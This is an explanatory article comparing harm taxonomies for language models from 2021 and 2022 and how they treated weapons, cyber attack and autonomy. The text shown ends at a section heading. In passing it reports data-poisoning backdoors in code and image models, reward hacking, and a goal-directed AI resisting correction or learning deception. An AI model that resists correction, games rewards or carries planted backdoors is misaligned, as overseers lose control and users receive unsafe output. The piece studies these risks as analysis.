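# Harm taxonomies for language models in 2021 and 2022, and how they treated weapons, cyber attack and autonomy

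## Language models and their known dangers in 2020

A harm taxonomy sorts the ways a technology may hurt people into categories, to guide research, testing or policy. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, at Stanford University and elsewhere published taxonomies for language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. These mostly covered discrimination, exclusion, misinformation, privacy and environmental cost. Some included a few lines on weapons, cyber attack and autonomous action, while others didn't mention them.

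The weapons discussed here are mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN). A model that gave someone correct instructions for making one would create an information hazard, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Cyber attack covers breaking into computer systems and writing malicious software to do so. Autonomy risk is the risk that a system pursues long tasks by itself and takes harmful actions that nobody asked for.

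Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues hoped that the DeepMind list, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), would inform the decisions of organisations that build models, contribute to public discussion and guide research on reducing risks. Sorting harms by origin helps because harms with different origins tend to need different remedies. If a model leaks somebody's private data from its training text, its developers can clean that text. If a fraudster uses the model to write scams, cleaning the text does little, and the developers may have to restrict access.

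Most of these lists took a sociotechnical view, in which a system includes the people, institutions and inequalities around the technology, and harm arises from their interaction. For example, a model that handles one dialect badly does no harm in a laboratory until a public office uses it to process applications from people who speak that dialect. Hazard analysis, a method from safety engineering, starts instead from a system's tested capabilities and conditions of use and works out how it could cause harm. This makes it easier to find dangers that have not yet harmed anyone, provided that someone has tested for the capability.

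### What the models could do

A language model is a program trained to predict text, which can therefore generate it. The idea took its modern form in speech recognition. In the 1970s and 1980s a group under Frederick Jelinek, drawing on the earlier statistics of Andrey Markov and Claude Shannon, split the job of transcribing a recording into two parts. Among all the sentences *w* that a speaker might have uttered, the machine looks for the one that makes this product largest:

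p(*w*) × p(sound | *w*)

The factor on the right measures how well the sentence fits the recording. The factor on the left, p(*w*), is the language model, which measures how probable the sentence is regardless of the recording. When a recording fits "ice cream" and "I scream" equally well, the one with the higher p(*w*) is chosen.

Later systems predicted words without using a recording. By repeatedly predicting the next word and adding it to the text, a program can write whole pages. Since 2017 most such programs have used the transformer, a network design whose "self-attention" layers weigh the surrounding words when processing each word. Engineers measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

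OpenAI, an American AI company, announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The company had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion, more than a hundred times as many. Its training text came to 570 gigabytes, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021).

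GPT-3 was surprising because people could give it a new task without training it further. Until then, developers usually trained a model further on thousands of labelled examples for each task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) left the parameters unchanged and put the task in the prompt, usually with ten to a hundred worked examples. Prompted with examples, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly every time, three-digit numbers 80.2 per cent of the time and five-digit numbers about 10 per cent of the time. It scored 65.2 per cent on analogy questions from an American college entrance test, compared with an average of 57 per cent among applicants.

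The result most relevant to harm came from a test of fake news. The team took 25 headlines and subtitles from a news site and had models of several sizes write an article of about 200 words for each. They showed these articles alongside the human originals to around 80 American participants per model. Participants told the two apart with 86 per cent accuracy when the articles came from a deliberately bad control model, and with 52 per cent accuracy when they came from the full GPT-3. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Accuracy was also 52 per cent for GPT-3 articles of about 500 words.

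GPT-3 also failed at some simple tasks. It had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge, could not reverse the letters of a word, and did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implied another. Over long passages it repeated itself, contradicted itself and became incoherent. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field, also listed unpredictable and inaccurate text among the model's shortcomings.

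GPT-3 took in text and produced text. It could write computer code, but somebody had to copy the code and run it. Its output could reach a victim only through a person who chose to use it, or through software that a person had built around the model. Brown and colleagues listed among the limits of their approach that useful systems such as virtual assistants might be better understood as taking "goal-directed actions rather than just making predictions". In 2020, autonomy risk therefore concerned machines that did not yet exist. The risk of cyber attack was closer, and it came closer still in 2021 when OpenAI released Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 trained on code.

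### Warnings already on record

Concern about deliberate misuse of AI was older than GPT-2. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) reported the results of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford and the research that followed. Its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, security firms and OpenAI. The report covered AI that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, and sorted the threats into digital, physical and political ones. It counted as malicious use any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. In writing on language models, the term usually covers only harm that a person deliberately uses a model to cause.

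Brundage and colleagues argued that AI could weaken the trade-off between the scale and the effectiveness of digital attacks. A criminal can send the same crude email to a million people and fool very few, or study one victim and write a message that this person will believe. The tailored attack, called spear phishing, works better but takes skilled labour. If a machine does the research and the writing, an attacker can send tailored messages to many people. Researchers at the security firm ZeroFox had already built a system that wrote personalised tweets and got a high rate of clicks on links that could have been malicious. Brundage and colleagues also expected AI to speed up the search for software flaws. They acknowledged that they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, and that the winner of a 2016 contest for self-directed hacking programs had done poorly against human experts.

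The physical threats involved drones, robots and vehicles. In one invented scenario, a cleaning robot follows a ministry's own robots into the building, sweeps corridors until it recognises the finance minister, and explodes. The Islamic State had already used armed drones flown by human pilots. Software for face recognition, navigation and swarming was free to download, and the paper warned that it could let one person do the damage of many. The political threats included mass surveillance by authoritarian states, fabricated video, and propaganda tailored to each reader. The scenarios were illustrations, and the paper warned that some might not be technically possible within five years.

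Brundage and colleagues covered AI of every kind and said little about language models, but two of the threats they described, tailored fraud and tailored propaganda, also applied to these models. Virologists had argued over whether to publish experiments that make organisms more dangerous in order to understand them, and Brundage and colleagues recommended that debate as an example to follow when deciding which AI results to withhold.

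A year later OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. It released the model in four sizes over nine months, starting with 124 million parameters. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that the decision started an argument among researchers, though some continued to recommend staged release. OpenAI's final report on the experiment, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), divided possible abusers into three tiers: unskilled individuals, people able to build a tool such as a spam program, and well-funded groups with long-term aims, often backed by states. The team monitored forums used by people in the lower tiers. Some users discussed abusing GPT-2, mostly after press coverage, but the discussion had faded by May 2019. The team found no clear sharing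 of malicious code and no large-scale misuse.

Solaiman and colleagues admitted that monitoring forums cannot detect a state agency that keeps quiet, and they knew that several governments had experimented with language models. Their partners at the Middlebury Institute, a graduate school with a centre for the study of terrorism, trained copies of GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing, and the copies produced text that was somewhat consistent with each ideology. Two members of that centre, McGuffie and Newhouse, tested GPT-3 in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020) and judged it significantly better than GPT-2 at writing extremist text. They considered OpenAI's controls strong and saw a greater danger in copies that nobody would control.

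Brown and colleagues devoted a section of the GPT-3 paper to the model's effects on society, covering misuse, bias and, briefly, energy use. For misuse, they borrowed a rule from computer security that risk combines the likelihood of an attack with its impact. They reasoned that language models could help with any harmful activity that depends on writing, and they named misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent essays, and the cover stories swindlers use to win trust. They had monitored misuse since GPT-2 and found few experiments and no successful deployments. Professional analysts of state-backed groups told them that language models might not yet be worth much investment, since nobody had shown that the models produced text better than existing methods.

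They attributed the lull to the models' unreliability. A propaganda bot that writes sensibly 99 per cent of the time saves labour, but someone must still read everything to catch the nonsense in the remaining 1 per cent, which limits how far the operation can grow. They expected this limit to weaken as models became more consistent. The argument was careful about propaganda, but it did not cover a user who needs one correct answer and can discard ninety-nine bad ones, as someone looking for working attack code might.

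The bias tests took up more room than the misuse analysis and contained far more measurement. For 388 occupations, the team fed GPT-3 openings such as "The detective was a" and compared the probability of a male word with that of a female word. The male word was more likely for 83 per cent of the occupations. The team also averaged the logarithm of P(female | context) / P(male | context) over all occupations, so that zero meant balance and a negative score favoured male words. The plain opening scored −1.11. Adding "competent" before the occupation lowered the score to −2.14, while "incompetent" left it nearly unchanged at −1.15. If these are natural logarithms, the typical female word had about a third of the male word's probability in the plain case and about an eighth in the "competent" case. Other tests counted the words the model produced near the names of groups. Words such as "terrorism"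 appeared near Islam more often than near other religions, and in five of seven model sizes the words near "Black" had the lowest sentiment score of any racial group. The team cautioned that their prompts had steered the models toward race, and that a passage about slavery would score as negative whatever its attitude.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, discussed energy use by comparing the computation needed for training. GPT-3 took several thousand petaflop/s-days (one is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day), while the largest GPT-2 took tens. Running the trained model used little energy, roughly 0.4 kilowatt-hours for a hundred pages.

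On 14 October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and other universities met to discuss GPT-3 under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants report what someone said but not who said it. Alex Tamkin, Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Deep Ganguli wrote up the discussion. Brundage and Clark had also worked on the 2018 report and the GPT-2 report, and Clark on the GPT-3 paper.

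Disinformation was a major topic. One participant doubted that the danger was large, since photography and Photoshop had raised similar fears and the public had learned to be wary. Others thought that machines would undercut paid human propagandists, and everyone agreed that somebody should measure the costs. The group warned that OpenAI might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce its results, and said that the few leading organisations should use that time to set norms. Participants also discussed bias at length, and the effect on jobs that consist of reading and writing.

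Tamkin and colleagues closed with a list of open questions. They asked whether to worry more about profit-seekers who would flood the internet with low-grade spam or about states that would use persuasive text in disinformation campaigns. They also asked how cheaply and with how little skill an attacker could misuse a model, compared with other ways of reaching the same goal. Researchers now use the term uplift for how much a model improves a person's success at a harmful task compared with the tools they would otherwise have. Tamkin and colleagues had therefore raised the central question of later weapons testing by early 2021, though the examples around it were spam and propaganda.

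### The vocabulary of fairness research

Research on bias in language technology involved more people than research on misuse, and it supplied the later taxonomies with many of their categories. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) sorted 146 papers on bias using a distinction between representational and allocative harm, which it credits to 2017 work by Solon Barocas and others and by Kate Crawford. A system does representational harm when it portrays a social group less favourably than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. GPT-3's tendency to produce text about terrorism near the word Islam is an example. A system does allocative harm (some authors write "allocational") when it distributes resources or opportunities unfairly, as when a loan-scoring program withholds credit from one group.

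Representational harm can lead to allocative harm. A model that associates professional competence with men does representational harm immediately, and it also does allocative harm if an employer uses it to filter job applications. Blodgett and colleagues objected to papers that treated such stereotypes as harmful only because of their effects on a hypothetical hiring system. They argued that demeaning people is harmful in itself because language helps keep social hierarchies in place. They also found that 30 of the 146 papers gave allocative harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

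They mainly demanded that authors state which behaviour of a system is harmful, how, to whom and why, and that they learn this from the communities affected. This demand suits harms that people already experience, but it is hard to meet for a pathogen release or a break-in by a program acting alone, because in 2020 there was no affected community to ask. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) still uses Crawford's terms to divide harms.

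### Three ways to leave a danger at the edge

A document can give a danger little attention in three ways, and the difference matters when judging the document. In marginal listing, the risk has a brief entry with little evidence and no mitigation. In deferral, the authors name the risk but place it outside their scope, usually as distant or speculative, and may point to other literature. In omission, they neither list the risk nor mention leaving it out.

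To tell whether a document treats a risk as marginal, defers it or omits it, a reader can first look for the risk in the document's list of harms. If the risk has an entry, the reader can compare it with the others. A two-sentence entry is marginal if other harms get a page each with experiments and remedies, but ordinary if every harm gets two sentences. If the risk has no entry, the reader can check the passage on scope and limitations. The document defers the risk if that passage names it or a class of risks that plainly includes it. A general remark that other harms exist is not a deferral, because readers can't learn from it what to look for elsewhere. If the risk appears in neither place, the document omits it.

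| Placement | Example from the early record |
|---|---|
| Marginal listing | Brown and colleagues name fraudulent academic essays in a list, with no evidence and no remedy |
| Deferral | Brundage and colleagues mention AI that surpasses people at every task and put its consequences outside their main scope |
| Omission | Tamkin and colleagues record code generation as an ability of GPT-3 and have no entry for malicious code or for weapons |

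Deferring a danger does not necessarily imply that it is remote. Brundage and colleagues also excluded the threats of companies competing by cutting back on safety and of autonomous weapons causing conflicts to escalate out of control. They called such threats "real, important, and urgent" but left them out because their subject was deliberate attack. DeepMind's 2021 report labels a risk "observed" when there is evidence of it in language models and "anticipated" when there is not yet, but an anticipated risk may still have a full entry.

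The GPT-3 paper mentions malware in its section on misuse, but only as something that criminals discuss on forums and spread by phishing, never as something that the model might write. It explains why criminals favour phishing and how a model would make it cheaper, but gives essay fraud only a phrase in a list and does not mention weapons in its impact section. Goal-directed action comes up in the chapter on limitations, in a discussion of what a more useful system might do.

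## Two surveys of 2021: "Stochastic Parrots" and the Stanford foundation models report

In October 2020, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Shmargaret Shmitchell submitted a paper that asked whether language models could be too big. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Gebru, who co-directed Google's AI ethics team, were joint first authors. According to *Stochastic Parrots*, an article in Science for the People named after the paper, Google dismissed Gebru after she refused to take her name off it, nine days before the paper was accepted. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) appeared in March 2021 at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. It mostly drew together other people's findings, and Bender told UW News, her university's news service, that it was the first exhaustive review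 of the risks of this fast-growing technology.

"Stochastic Parrots" began with the growth in the size of language models. BERT, a widely used model from 2019, had 340 million parameters and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. By early 2021, a model called Switch-C had 1.57 trillion parameters, more than four thousand times as many, and was trained on 745 gigabytes of text.

### Energy and web text

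Bender and colleagues discussed environmental harm first, using figures from Emma Strubell's group. The group had estimated that training one BERT model used about as much energy as a flight across the United States. Training a large transformer together with neural architecture search, in which a computer tries out many designs, emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. The group also estimated that raising an English-to-German translation model's score on BLEU, a standard measure of machine translation, by 0.1 cost $150,000 in computing.

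The environmental harm of large models mattered in "Stochastic Parrots" largely because of who suffers it. The paper asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which the sea will probably cover by 2100, or the 800,000 people hit by floods in Sudan to suffer the effects of ever larger English models when nobody was building similar models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

Larger models also need more text. Developers collect it from the web, and each step favours people who already dominate public discussion. The text for GPT-2 came from pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men and 64 per cent were between 18 and 29. On Twitter, people who received death threats sometimes lost their accounts while the senders kept theirs. Developers filtered the text for Switch-C by removing every page that contained any of about 400 words,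 most of them related to sex. Bender and colleagues expected this to remove many pages written by and for gay and transgender people, though nobody had counted them.

Testing the finished model addresses only part of the problem. Some automatic toxicity scorers give higher scores to sentences that merely mention a marginalised group, and testers have to know in advance which groups to check. Bender and colleagues proposed budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much text as the developers could document.

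### Fluent text without meaning

By 2020 language models were scoring well on tests of language understanding, but researchers who removed accidental clues from such tests found that the models had relied on them. Bender and Alexander Koller had also argued that a language pairs forms with meanings, and that a program given only text has access only to the forms. Bender and colleagues concluded that the models did not understand language, however well they scored.

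On this view, readers supply the meaning. People interpret language by building a partial picture of who produced it, what that person knows and what they intend, even when no such person exists. As an example, the paper reprints a set of questions and answers about the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary company, that McGuffie and Newhouse had obtained from GPT-3. The passage describes the career of the group's leader in detail and reads like the work of someone who knows the subject. Bender and colleagues described the program behind it as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability, and called it a stochastic parrot.

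Most of the harms listed in "Stochastic Parrots" follow from readers taking a model's text seriously. A model repeats the stereotypes in its training text. Readers who belong to the stereotyped group suffer psychological harm, while others have their prejudices confirmed and may act on them. People then publish the text, and it enters the training data of the next model. Fluency also hides mistakes in translation. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his Arabic "good morning" as "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew.

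Two of the harms can occur without a reader trusting the model's text. If developers build a model into software that sorts people or documents, the model's biases influence decisions that the people affected never see. A model can also reproduce personal information from its training text, and larger models do this more readily than smaller ones.

"Stochastic Parrots" discusses deliberate misuse in one paragraph. It mentions services that write term papers and bots that post on social media, then turns to extremism. McGuffie and Newhouse had shown that GPT-3 could write as a conspiracy theorist, and every example in their study came from the first or second attempt at a prompt. A group could fill a message board with such posts to make newcomers feel surrounded by like-minded people. This would harm the recruits and, probably more severely, the victims of their violence. The paper cites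 no group that had done this.

That violence is the closest "Stochastic Parrots" comes to weapons. Its main text doesn't mention weapons, malware or systems that act on their own. Its one remark on obtaining harmful information from a model concerns "dangerous knowledge", with advice on avoiding tax as the example. In its scenario, the person asking knows the answer isn't credible but uses it as a clue to what the training text contains, in order to search for the real information elsewhere.

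### Why a parrot has no dangerous abilities

The tax example follows from the rest of the argument. If a model only recombines text, any correct instructions it produces must come from something a person wrote, so a malicious user gains little more from it than from a search engine. On this view, a model makes plausible text easy to produce but can't make an incompetent person competent. A taxonomy built on this view covers deception, prejudice and leaked data, but has no obvious place for a model that solves a technical problem for an attacker.

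Whether the model understands anything matters less for code than for essays. A computer runs a program without interpreting its author's intentions, so code that breaks into a server does the same damage whether a skilled person wrote it or a model stitched it together by probability. The evidence about accidental clues showed that test scores had exaggerated understanding, but it didn't establish a limit on what a larger model might produce. An attacker can also throw away code that fails. Bender and colleagues didn't discuss code, and they published several months before OpenAI released Codex.

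The recommendations in "Stochastic Parrots" were broader than its list of harms. The paper asked developers to run a "pre-mortem", in which a team supposes that its project has failed and works backwards to possible causes. It also asked researchers to stay alert to dual use, meaning that the same technology can serve good and bad purposes. A team that followed this advice might well have thought of malware. But the dual-use problem the paper worked through was how to keep large models for speech recognition, which provides captions for deaf people, while preventing the harms of synthetic text. Its call for vigilance was general, so the paper counts as omitting weapons, cyber attack and autonomy.

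### The Stanford report

In August 2021 a much larger group, with more than a hundred contributors, published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a survey that took the abilities of models more seriously. Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, had started the project that March. The survey introduced the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks, and it included image models as well as language models. The group revised the text in July 2022.

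Two ideas run through the report, emergence and homogenisation. Emergence means that a model's behaviour arises from training rather than design, as when GPT-3 proved able to learn a task from its prompt. Homogenisation means that many products are built on the same few models and inherit their faults. The philosophy chapter concludes that scepticism about whether future models could understand language "may be premature". As this might suggest, the report says more about dangerous abilities than "Stochastic Parrots" does, though the material is spread over several chapters.

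The part on society has six chapters, on inequity, misuse, the environment, law, economics and what the report calls the ethics of scale. The inequity chapter separates intrinsic biases, which are properties of the model, from extrinsic harms, which people suffer through a particular product. Speech recognition that works badly for speakers of African American English is an extrinsic harm, and it is more serious if employers use the software in job interviews or courts use it for transcripts. The chapter describes responsibility for such harms as hard to assign, because they appear in a product but may originate in the underlying model. It also notes that developers had no established way to pass complaints back to the company that made the model.

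The environment chapter turns the concern about energy into a calculation. The value of a model M is

V(M) = S(M) − C(M) − E(M) − O(M)

where S is its net benefit to society, C the social cost of its carbon emissions, E the cost of the energy and O the cost of side effects such as pollution from chip factories. For C, the chapter cites the US Environmental Protection Agency's upper estimate of $105 per tonne. At that price the 284 tonnes in "Stochastic Parrots" come to about $30,000, so the choice between the two framings matters. A sum in dollars looks small beside the budget of a large company, while the question of who gets flooded doesn't. Bommasani and colleagues allowed for this in part by asking developers to do more to reduce the damage when the benefits go to one group and the costs to another. They also pointed out that a shared model can save energy. In a hypothetical comparison,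 BERT became cheaper than training a new model for each task after about 80 tasks.

In the law chapter the topics include copyright, privacy and liability. The economics chapter deals with productivity, wages and the ownership of models.

### Misuse as harmful content

The chapter on misuse, by Antoine Bosselut, Shelby Grossman and Ben Newman, defines misuse as using a model for what it is meant to do, such as generating language, with the intent to cause harm. This definition is wide and would cover asking a model for malware or for help with a poison, because writing code and answering questions about chemistry are ordinary uses of a language model.

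Bosselut, Grossman and Newman worked through two narrower examples, manipulative content and harassment, and asked how models would change the quality, cost and personalisation of each. On quality, they argued that a state could deceive a foreign public without hiring native speakers, who might expose the operation. A harasser could make more convincing fakes, like the one that put the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub's face into a pornographic video and drove her out of public life for months. On cost, they cited a 2017 Russian influence operation aimed at Americans, with a budget of $12.2 million, and a later campaign that paid American freelancers $75 to $200 per article. A few editors correcting a model's drafts would cost less. On personalisation, they described how Russian accounts had used different messages to tell Black Lives Matter activists and Texan secessionists that the United States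 should leave Syria.

These figures are the costs of work people did by hand. They show there was money to save, but Bommasani and colleagues had no measurement of how much a model would save.

Roughly the second half of the chapter is about detection. Fake profiles often used stolen photographs, which investigators can trace with an image search, but the search fails when a model generates new faces. The same models might become good detectors, since they can learn what machine-written text looks like and how false stories spread. Bosselut, Grossman and Newman expected an arms race between generators and detectors, and warned that detectors would sometimes block innocent people. Detection suits published content but does little against a person who asks a model a question and keeps the answer private, although the chapter says companies would need to look for misuse of their own services.

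### Cyber attack in the chapters on security and release

In the Stanford report's security chapter, Florian Tramèr, Rohith Kuditipudi and Xuechen Li used the traditional division of computer security into confidentiality, integrity and availability. They compared a foundation model to an operating system, because an attacker who corrupts it puts every application built on it at risk, and securing it well benefits them all. They cited an experiment in which researchers made a code-completion program suggest insecure code by adding a few malicious files to its training data. Another experiment found that an attacker could plant a fault in an image model by changing two of its three million training examples.

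In these cases the model is the target. A footnote limits the chapter to "security *for* foundation models" and refers readers to the misuse chapter for applications of models to security, such as detecting toxic content. The chapter does discuss dual use, with the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. CLIP had learned facial features well enough for someone to turn it into a face-recognition system, a use its makers had declared out of scope. For more on dual use, the chapter again refers readers to the misuse chapter, which is about propaganda and harassment.

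Cyber attack appears in the chapter on the ethics of scale, in a passage about whether companies should release their models. Kathleen Creel and eight colleagues reasoned that groups capable of large-scale disinformation, cyberwarfare or targeted phishing could probably build a similar model themselves. Withholding a model would not stop these groups, so the harms they might cause should not weigh heavily in the decision. Creel and her colleagues gave more weight to harm by people who can use a model but can't build one, such as spam, abuse, fake reviews and cheating on tests, but judged that the benefits of release were greater.

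The argument works for a state with its own laboratories. It doesn't cover a criminal gang that could break into a hospital's computers with some help but could never train a model of its own. Elsewhere in the same report, Bosselut, Grossman and Newman argued that models would lower the skill and money needed for harmful activity. If that holds for hacking as well as propaganda, the list of harms from weaker groups should have included hacking.

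### Safety as a problem for later models

Alex Tamkin, who had helped write up the meeting on GPT-3, wrote the chapter on AI safety and alignment with Geoff Keeling, Jack Ryan and Sydney von Arx. Alignment is the effort to make a system pursue the goals people want it to pursue. They described the field as concerned with accidents, hazards and risks from advanced AI, especially those that affect whole communities or societies. Global catastrophic risks, meaning harm on the scale of a nuclear war or a rapid ecological collapse, were a particular concern. They wrote that current models "may be far from posing such risks", but they cited no test and immediately added that the breadth of the models' abilities was striking.

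Most earlier work on AI safety had studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that earn rewards. Such a program may earn rewards in ways its designers did not intend. One simulated aircraft learned to get a perfect landing score by producing enormous forces that exploited a flaw in the simulator. A program with a fixed goal may also have reason to resist correction, since changing its goal would make the original one harder to achieve.

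Foundation models complicated this because their developers hadn't trained them to pursue goals. Tamkin and his co-authors explained how goal-directed behaviour could arise anyway. People often write to achieve something, such as persuading a reader, and a model that predicts persuasive text well may acquire a general ability to argue. A robot that learns by imitating people on video might punch its operator if the videos included boxing. Training many agents together in a rich simulated world might encourage deception and strategic planning. Tamkin and his co-authors gave autonomy risk a full treatment, with a mechanism and a research programme, but placed the danger in more advanced systems.

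They also explained why people should be careful about declaring a model harmless. GPT-3 became much better at addition when the prompt had commas in the numbers. Because small changes of wording can have large effects and nobody can try every prompt, it is hard to be certain that a model can't do a task. That reasoning also applies to questions about pathogens or software flaws, and it weakens the remark that current models may be far from catastrophic risk.

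The chapter describes two ways a model could cause a catastrophe without anyone intending it. In the first, a model fails in an unfamiliar situation. If it controls a warfare system, it might set off weapons and start a conflict, and if it runs several critical services, they might all fail together. In the second, an institution uses a model to maximise something easy to measure, such as profit or economic output, and damages the environment or international relations.

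### Between misuse and safety

Each of the report's 26 sections had its own team of authors, which explains much about how the report divided up the risks. The misuse team covered people with bad intentions and took its examples from propaganda and harassment, which Grossman had already studied. The safety team covered catastrophes and took its examples from accidents and badly chosen goals. Someone who uses a model to make a biological weapon has bad intentions and may cause a catastrophe, so the case belonged partly to both teams, but neither discussed it. The safety chapter mentions chemistry as a problem of supervision, since a person may be unable to judge a new reaction that a model proposes.

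The misuse chapter assigns to the security chapter any case in which attackers exploit a model's "unintentional abilities". The security chapter covers only the protection of models, so it doesn't address an unplanned ability to hack either.

The division of labour made the gap easy to miss, but not inevitable. Liang and Rishi Bommasani advised the individual teams, the authors held many discussions across sections, and Tamkin worked on both the safety chapter and the one that mentions cyberwarfare. The authors also knew of the connection to biology, since the introduction lists protein sequences and organic molecules among the data people were using to train such models. Still, each team could reasonably suppose that another team was covering hostile uses of such abilities.

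| Document | Risk | Placement | Supporting passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and colleagues | Weapons | Omission | The harms section mentions violence by extremist recruits but no weapon |
| Bender and colleagues | Cyber attack | Omission | The harms section covers the extraction of personal data from a model; its "dangerous knowledge" is tax advice |
| Bender and colleagues | Autonomy | Omission | The harms come from text that people read and from software that classifies or searches |
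| Bommasani and colleagues | Weapons | Marginal listing | Section 4.9 has one clause on a warfare system discharging weapons by accident |
| Bommasani and colleagues | Cyber attack | Marginal listing | Section 5.6 names cyberwarfare once and gives it little weight in release decisions |
| Bommasani and colleagues | Autonomy | Full entry, as a risk of future models | Section 4.9 explains how goal-directed behaviour and deception could arise |

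## DeepMind's list of twenty-one risks, December 2021 and June 2022

DeepMind published its list of harms twice. The December 2021 report ran to about forty pages before its bibliography. *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), a shorter version in nine dense pages, came out in June 2022 at the conference that had published "Stochastic Parrots" the year before. The same 23 people wrote both versions, and all had a DeepMind affiliation.

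The team explained its method more fully in June 2022. It first held horizon-scanning workshops, in which DeepMind researchers tried to spot problems before anyone had run into them. It then reviewed the literature to understand the risks better and to make sure that the workshops had left no gaps. It read work on technology and society, gender studies, philosophy and political science; research on safety, robustness and the testing of language models; and policy papers, reports by civil society groups and news articles.

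A literature review can only find dangers that someone in the chosen fields has written about. The team read AI safety research, and both versions mention safety researchers' worries, though mostly to exclude them. The team's lists of fields don't include biology, chemistry, arms control or computer security. Policy papers could have covered those subjects, but neither version's body text cites a work devoted to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

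### Six areas and their labels

Weidinger and colleagues grouped the risks by the mechanism behind them. Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity arise because a model reproduces the unjust speech in its training text. In one experiment, GPT-3 linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23 per cent of test cases when completing analogies. Information hazards arise from true information, such as the phone numbers and email addresses that researchers extracted from GPT-2.

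Misinformation arises because a model learns which words are likely, and likely sentences are often false. The team argued that a model that is right 99 per cent of the time might be more dangerous than one right half the time, because people would come to rely on the more accurate one. Malicious uses come from people who intend harm. Human-computer interaction harms arise in conversation, for example when somebody trusts a chatbot too much because it seems human. The sixth area covers jobs, access to the technology and the environment. The team suspected that running the models would use more energy than training them, because Nvidia, the chipmaker, attributed 80 to 90 per cent of machine-learning computing to models already in use.

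Each risk carried one of the two labels, "observed" or "anticipated".

| Area | Risk in the 2021 report | Label in 2021 | Treatment in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Social stereotypes and unfair discrimination | Observed | Observed |
| | Exclusionary norms | Observed | Observed |
| | Toxic language | Observed | Observed |
| | Lower performance for some languages and social groups | Observed | Observed |
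| Information hazards | Leaking private information | Observed | Observed |
| | Correctly inferring private information | Anticipated | Anticipated |
| | Leaking or correctly inferring sensitive information | Anticipated | Absorbed into the two entries above |
| Misinformation harms | False or misleading information | Observed | Observed |
| | Material harm from false information, as in medicine or law | Observed | Observed |
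| | Leading users to unethical or illegal actions | Observed | Absorbed into the entry above |
| Malicious uses | Cheaper and more effective disinformation | Anticipated | Observed |
| | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Anticipated | Anticipated |
| | Code for cyber attacks, weapons or malicious use | Anticipated | Anticipated, for cyber security threats only |
| | Illegitimate surveillance and censorship | Anticipated | Anticipated |
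| Human-computer interaction harms | Overreliance on systems that seem human | Anticipated | Anticipated |
| | Exploiting user trust, nudging or manipulation | Anticipated | Anticipated, as two entries |
| | Stereotypes implied by a system's apparent gender or ethnicity | Observed | Observed |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | Environmental harm from operating models | Observed | Observed |
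| | Greater inequality and worse jobs | Anticipated | Anticipated |
| | Undermining creative economies | Anticipated | Anticipated |
| | Unequal access to the benefits | Observed | Anticipated |

The 2021 list has eleven observed risks and ten anticipated ones. The 2022 paper still gives the total as twenty-one, but it has only twenty entries with headings, ten of each kind, because the team merged two entries into their neighbours and split one in two.

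### What the scope rules removed

The 2021 report has a section on its limitations. The team worked from autumn 2020 to summer 2021, called the result a snapshot, and thought it had probably missed risks that would only emerge with time. It left out harms that occur while developers train a model, such as poor working conditions for data labelers, and didn't weigh the technology's benefits against its risks.

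Three further exclusions put autonomy risk outside the scope. The team set aside risks that depend on specific applications, risks from models that combine language with vision or robotics, and risks that depend on abilities several years away. A language model that acts by itself needs software to turn its text into actions, and that software is an application. It would also need a robot to act physically, and it would have needed skills that GPT-3 lacked. The team made an exception for conversational agents, which are an application but have their own risk area.

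The rule about future abilities excluded, for example, anything that depends on capabilities "several step changes beyond the state-of-the-art". The team didn't define a step change. The move from GPT-2 to GPT-3 took fifteen months. If that was one step change, two or three more at the same pace would have taken two and a half to four years. The boundary therefore depended on a forecast of how fast the field would move, and the team didn't explain how it had made that forecast. For some of the excluded risks, it referred readers to the literature on existential risk and AI safety. It separately excluded superintelligence, meaning machines that far surpass people, and cited Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

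The team shortened the scope section in 2022. They wrote that the paper "focuses on risks appearing in current state of the art LMs", but they labelled half of its risks as ones that had not appeared in any model.

### One entry in two versions

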